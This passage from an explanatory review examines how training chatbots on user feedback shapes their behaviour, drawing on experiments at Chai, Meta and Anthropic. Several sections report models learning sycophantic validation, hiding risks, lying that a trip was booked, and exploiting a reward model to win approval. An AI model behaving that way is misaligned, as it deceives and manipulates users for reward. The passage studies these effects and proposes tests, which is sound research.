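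The researchers randomly assigned new users, at least 10,000 per group, to chat with or without this filter for 30 days. Selecting for continued conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised the number of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. Selecting for replies that users didn't replace made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised the number still active by 24.7%. Combining the two signals raised that number by 30.3%. A company's choice of signal therefore affects how much longer conversations get and how many more users keep coming back.

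The only difference between the groups was the filter, so users' own signals almost certainly caused the extra use. The chatbot itself learned nothing, because the researchers did not retrain it, and this limits how far a habit can spread. A habit found in 1% of replies has a 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, chance of appearing in at least one of four replies, so the filter can at most roughly quadruple the habit's rate. Retraining the chatbot on the selected replies would remove this limit, because the next round would start from the higher rate.

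The experiment did not measure beliefs, moods or preferences. People may have come back because the replies were better, without having changed themselves. Chai could have tested this by giving both groups the same chatbot after day 30. If everyone originally assigned to the filter still used the app more, on average, than everyone assigned to no filter, the month with the filter would have changed them in some way.

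Han and colleagues did retrain the model, and their comparison at Meta is the closest to the test of removing the users' signal. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had the same rewards for safety and for helpfulness, the latter based on paid annotators' choices. Besides saying goodbye more often, the versions trained on hearts had a more cheerful tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

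Training Dana's assistant on hearts would probably make it less likely to offer to make the next decision, because users tend to give hearts to replies that close a conversation. Training it on Chai's continuation signal might well make it more likely to offer. Knowing only that an assistant was trained on user feedback is therefore not enough to predict which habits it will learn.

Rewarding hearts also lowered the helpfulness score, by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and made safety worse. Part of the cause may be that the heart reward left less room in training for the other goals. To separate this from the influence of the hearts themselves, Meta could train another version at the same weight with the hearts shuffled at random among the replies. The experiment is good evidence that training on users' approval made the model's manner more cheerful, but it did not test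 whether that manner changed users.

A habit can grow during reinforcement learning even if the reward does not directly favour it, so researchers should also check the reward itself. In Meta's work on its social chatbots, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn reward directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Emojis may also have accompanied cheerful wording that did earn reward.

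### What Claude's users rate highly

Anthropic started from ordinary conversations, looking for harmful patterns and then checking how users rated them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, where a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or where users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. A Claude model rated the severity, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

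The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Claude was usually agreeing too readily with something the user already believed, and didn't often invent things outright. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm.

In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These cases suggest that some people changed, but there is no baseline or comparison group to show whether Claude caused the change. A user who was already convinced they were under surveillance might have confronted the neighbours anyway.

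Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Those with signs of regrettable actions got a lower share. This is what we would expect if users reward the behaviour, but it doesn't show that they do. Reward encourages a behaviour only when replies that show it score higher than other replies to the same prompt, and these ratings come from different prompts.

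For example, suppose that however Claude answers, people who want agreement give a thumbs-up to 80% of their conversations, and an equally large group of other people to 60%. If Claude validates the user in half of the first group's conversations and a tenth of the second's, 77% of the validating conversations will get a thumbs-up, compared with 67% of the others, even though validation has no effect on the ratings.

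In a better test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. This suggests that training Claude with that reward would not have taught it the behaviour or removed it.

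The test would miss a small preference, because the model that labelled replies as disempowering was inconsistent. Averaging over 360 prompts could also hide a score that favours validation for some users and penalises it for others, as happened in the simulations where 2% of users were susceptible. The preference model also reflects more than what users like, so a reward built from raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might behave differently.

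The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, more steeply from about June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The mix of topics explains only part of the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the rate instead climbed over several months. Users were also disclosing more vulnerability. People may have grown more open with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic could test for a change in the model by running the late-2024 prompts through the models from both periods. Without that test, the rise can't be attributed to training, let alone to reward.

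### Rewarded for pleasing or for changing people

An assistant can learn to influence users even if training doesn't reward the influence itself. Users may reward flattery because they enjoy it, and any growth in their certainty or dependence may be a by-product. To predict what further training will do, we need to know whether the reward comes from users' enjoyment or from the change in them. If it comes from the change, training will favour whatever changes people most effectively, including methods they don't enjoy.

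The simulations by Williams and colleagues include both kinds. In the therapy setting, users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and the model earned immediate approval by supporting them. In the advice setting, users were undecided, and the model earned more when they went ahead and enjoyed the result. The booking lie also worked by changing what users believed, since they would be pleased only if they thought the trip was booked. A researcher could test this explanation of the advice setting by fixing the simulated users' decisions in advance, so that advice could not affect them, and training again. If the model stopped hiding the risks, the reward must have come from changing the decision.

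With real people, the same question calls for a trial in two steps. Researchers would randomly assign people to a flattering or a plain assistant for three months, then show everyone the same mixture of flattering and plain replies to rate. Suppose people from the plain group give a thumbs-up to 4% of plain replies and 6% of flattering ones, while people from the flattering group give one to 9% of flattering replies. The advantage of flattery then has two parts:

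9 − 4 = (6 − 4) + (9 − 6)

Two points come from users already liking flattery, and three from how three months of flattery changed them. To find out whether that change matters for training, a developer could train one model on everyone's ratings and another on ratings from newcomers only. If flattery increased equally in both models, the change in users would not be needed to explain the increase.

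The closest evidence favours the by-product explanation for warmth, at least when the reward is a rating of the conversation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warm models became more attached over the month, but warmth raised their ratings by less as time went on. Training on those ratings would therefore have rewarded warmth less as people became more attached. Training on a measure such as daily use could have a different effect, because people may keep returning to an assistant out of attachment after they enjoy it less. The trial fixed the number of sessions, so it couldn't test this.

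The reward sometimes favours replies that users don't like. Nie and colleagues describe a version of Meta's chatbots whose replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, according to a reward model trained on user traffic. In the live test, users who chatted with the new version engaged 2.9% less. It also used far more emojis. Training had exploited a weakness in the reward model, so the high score wasn't proof of what users liked.
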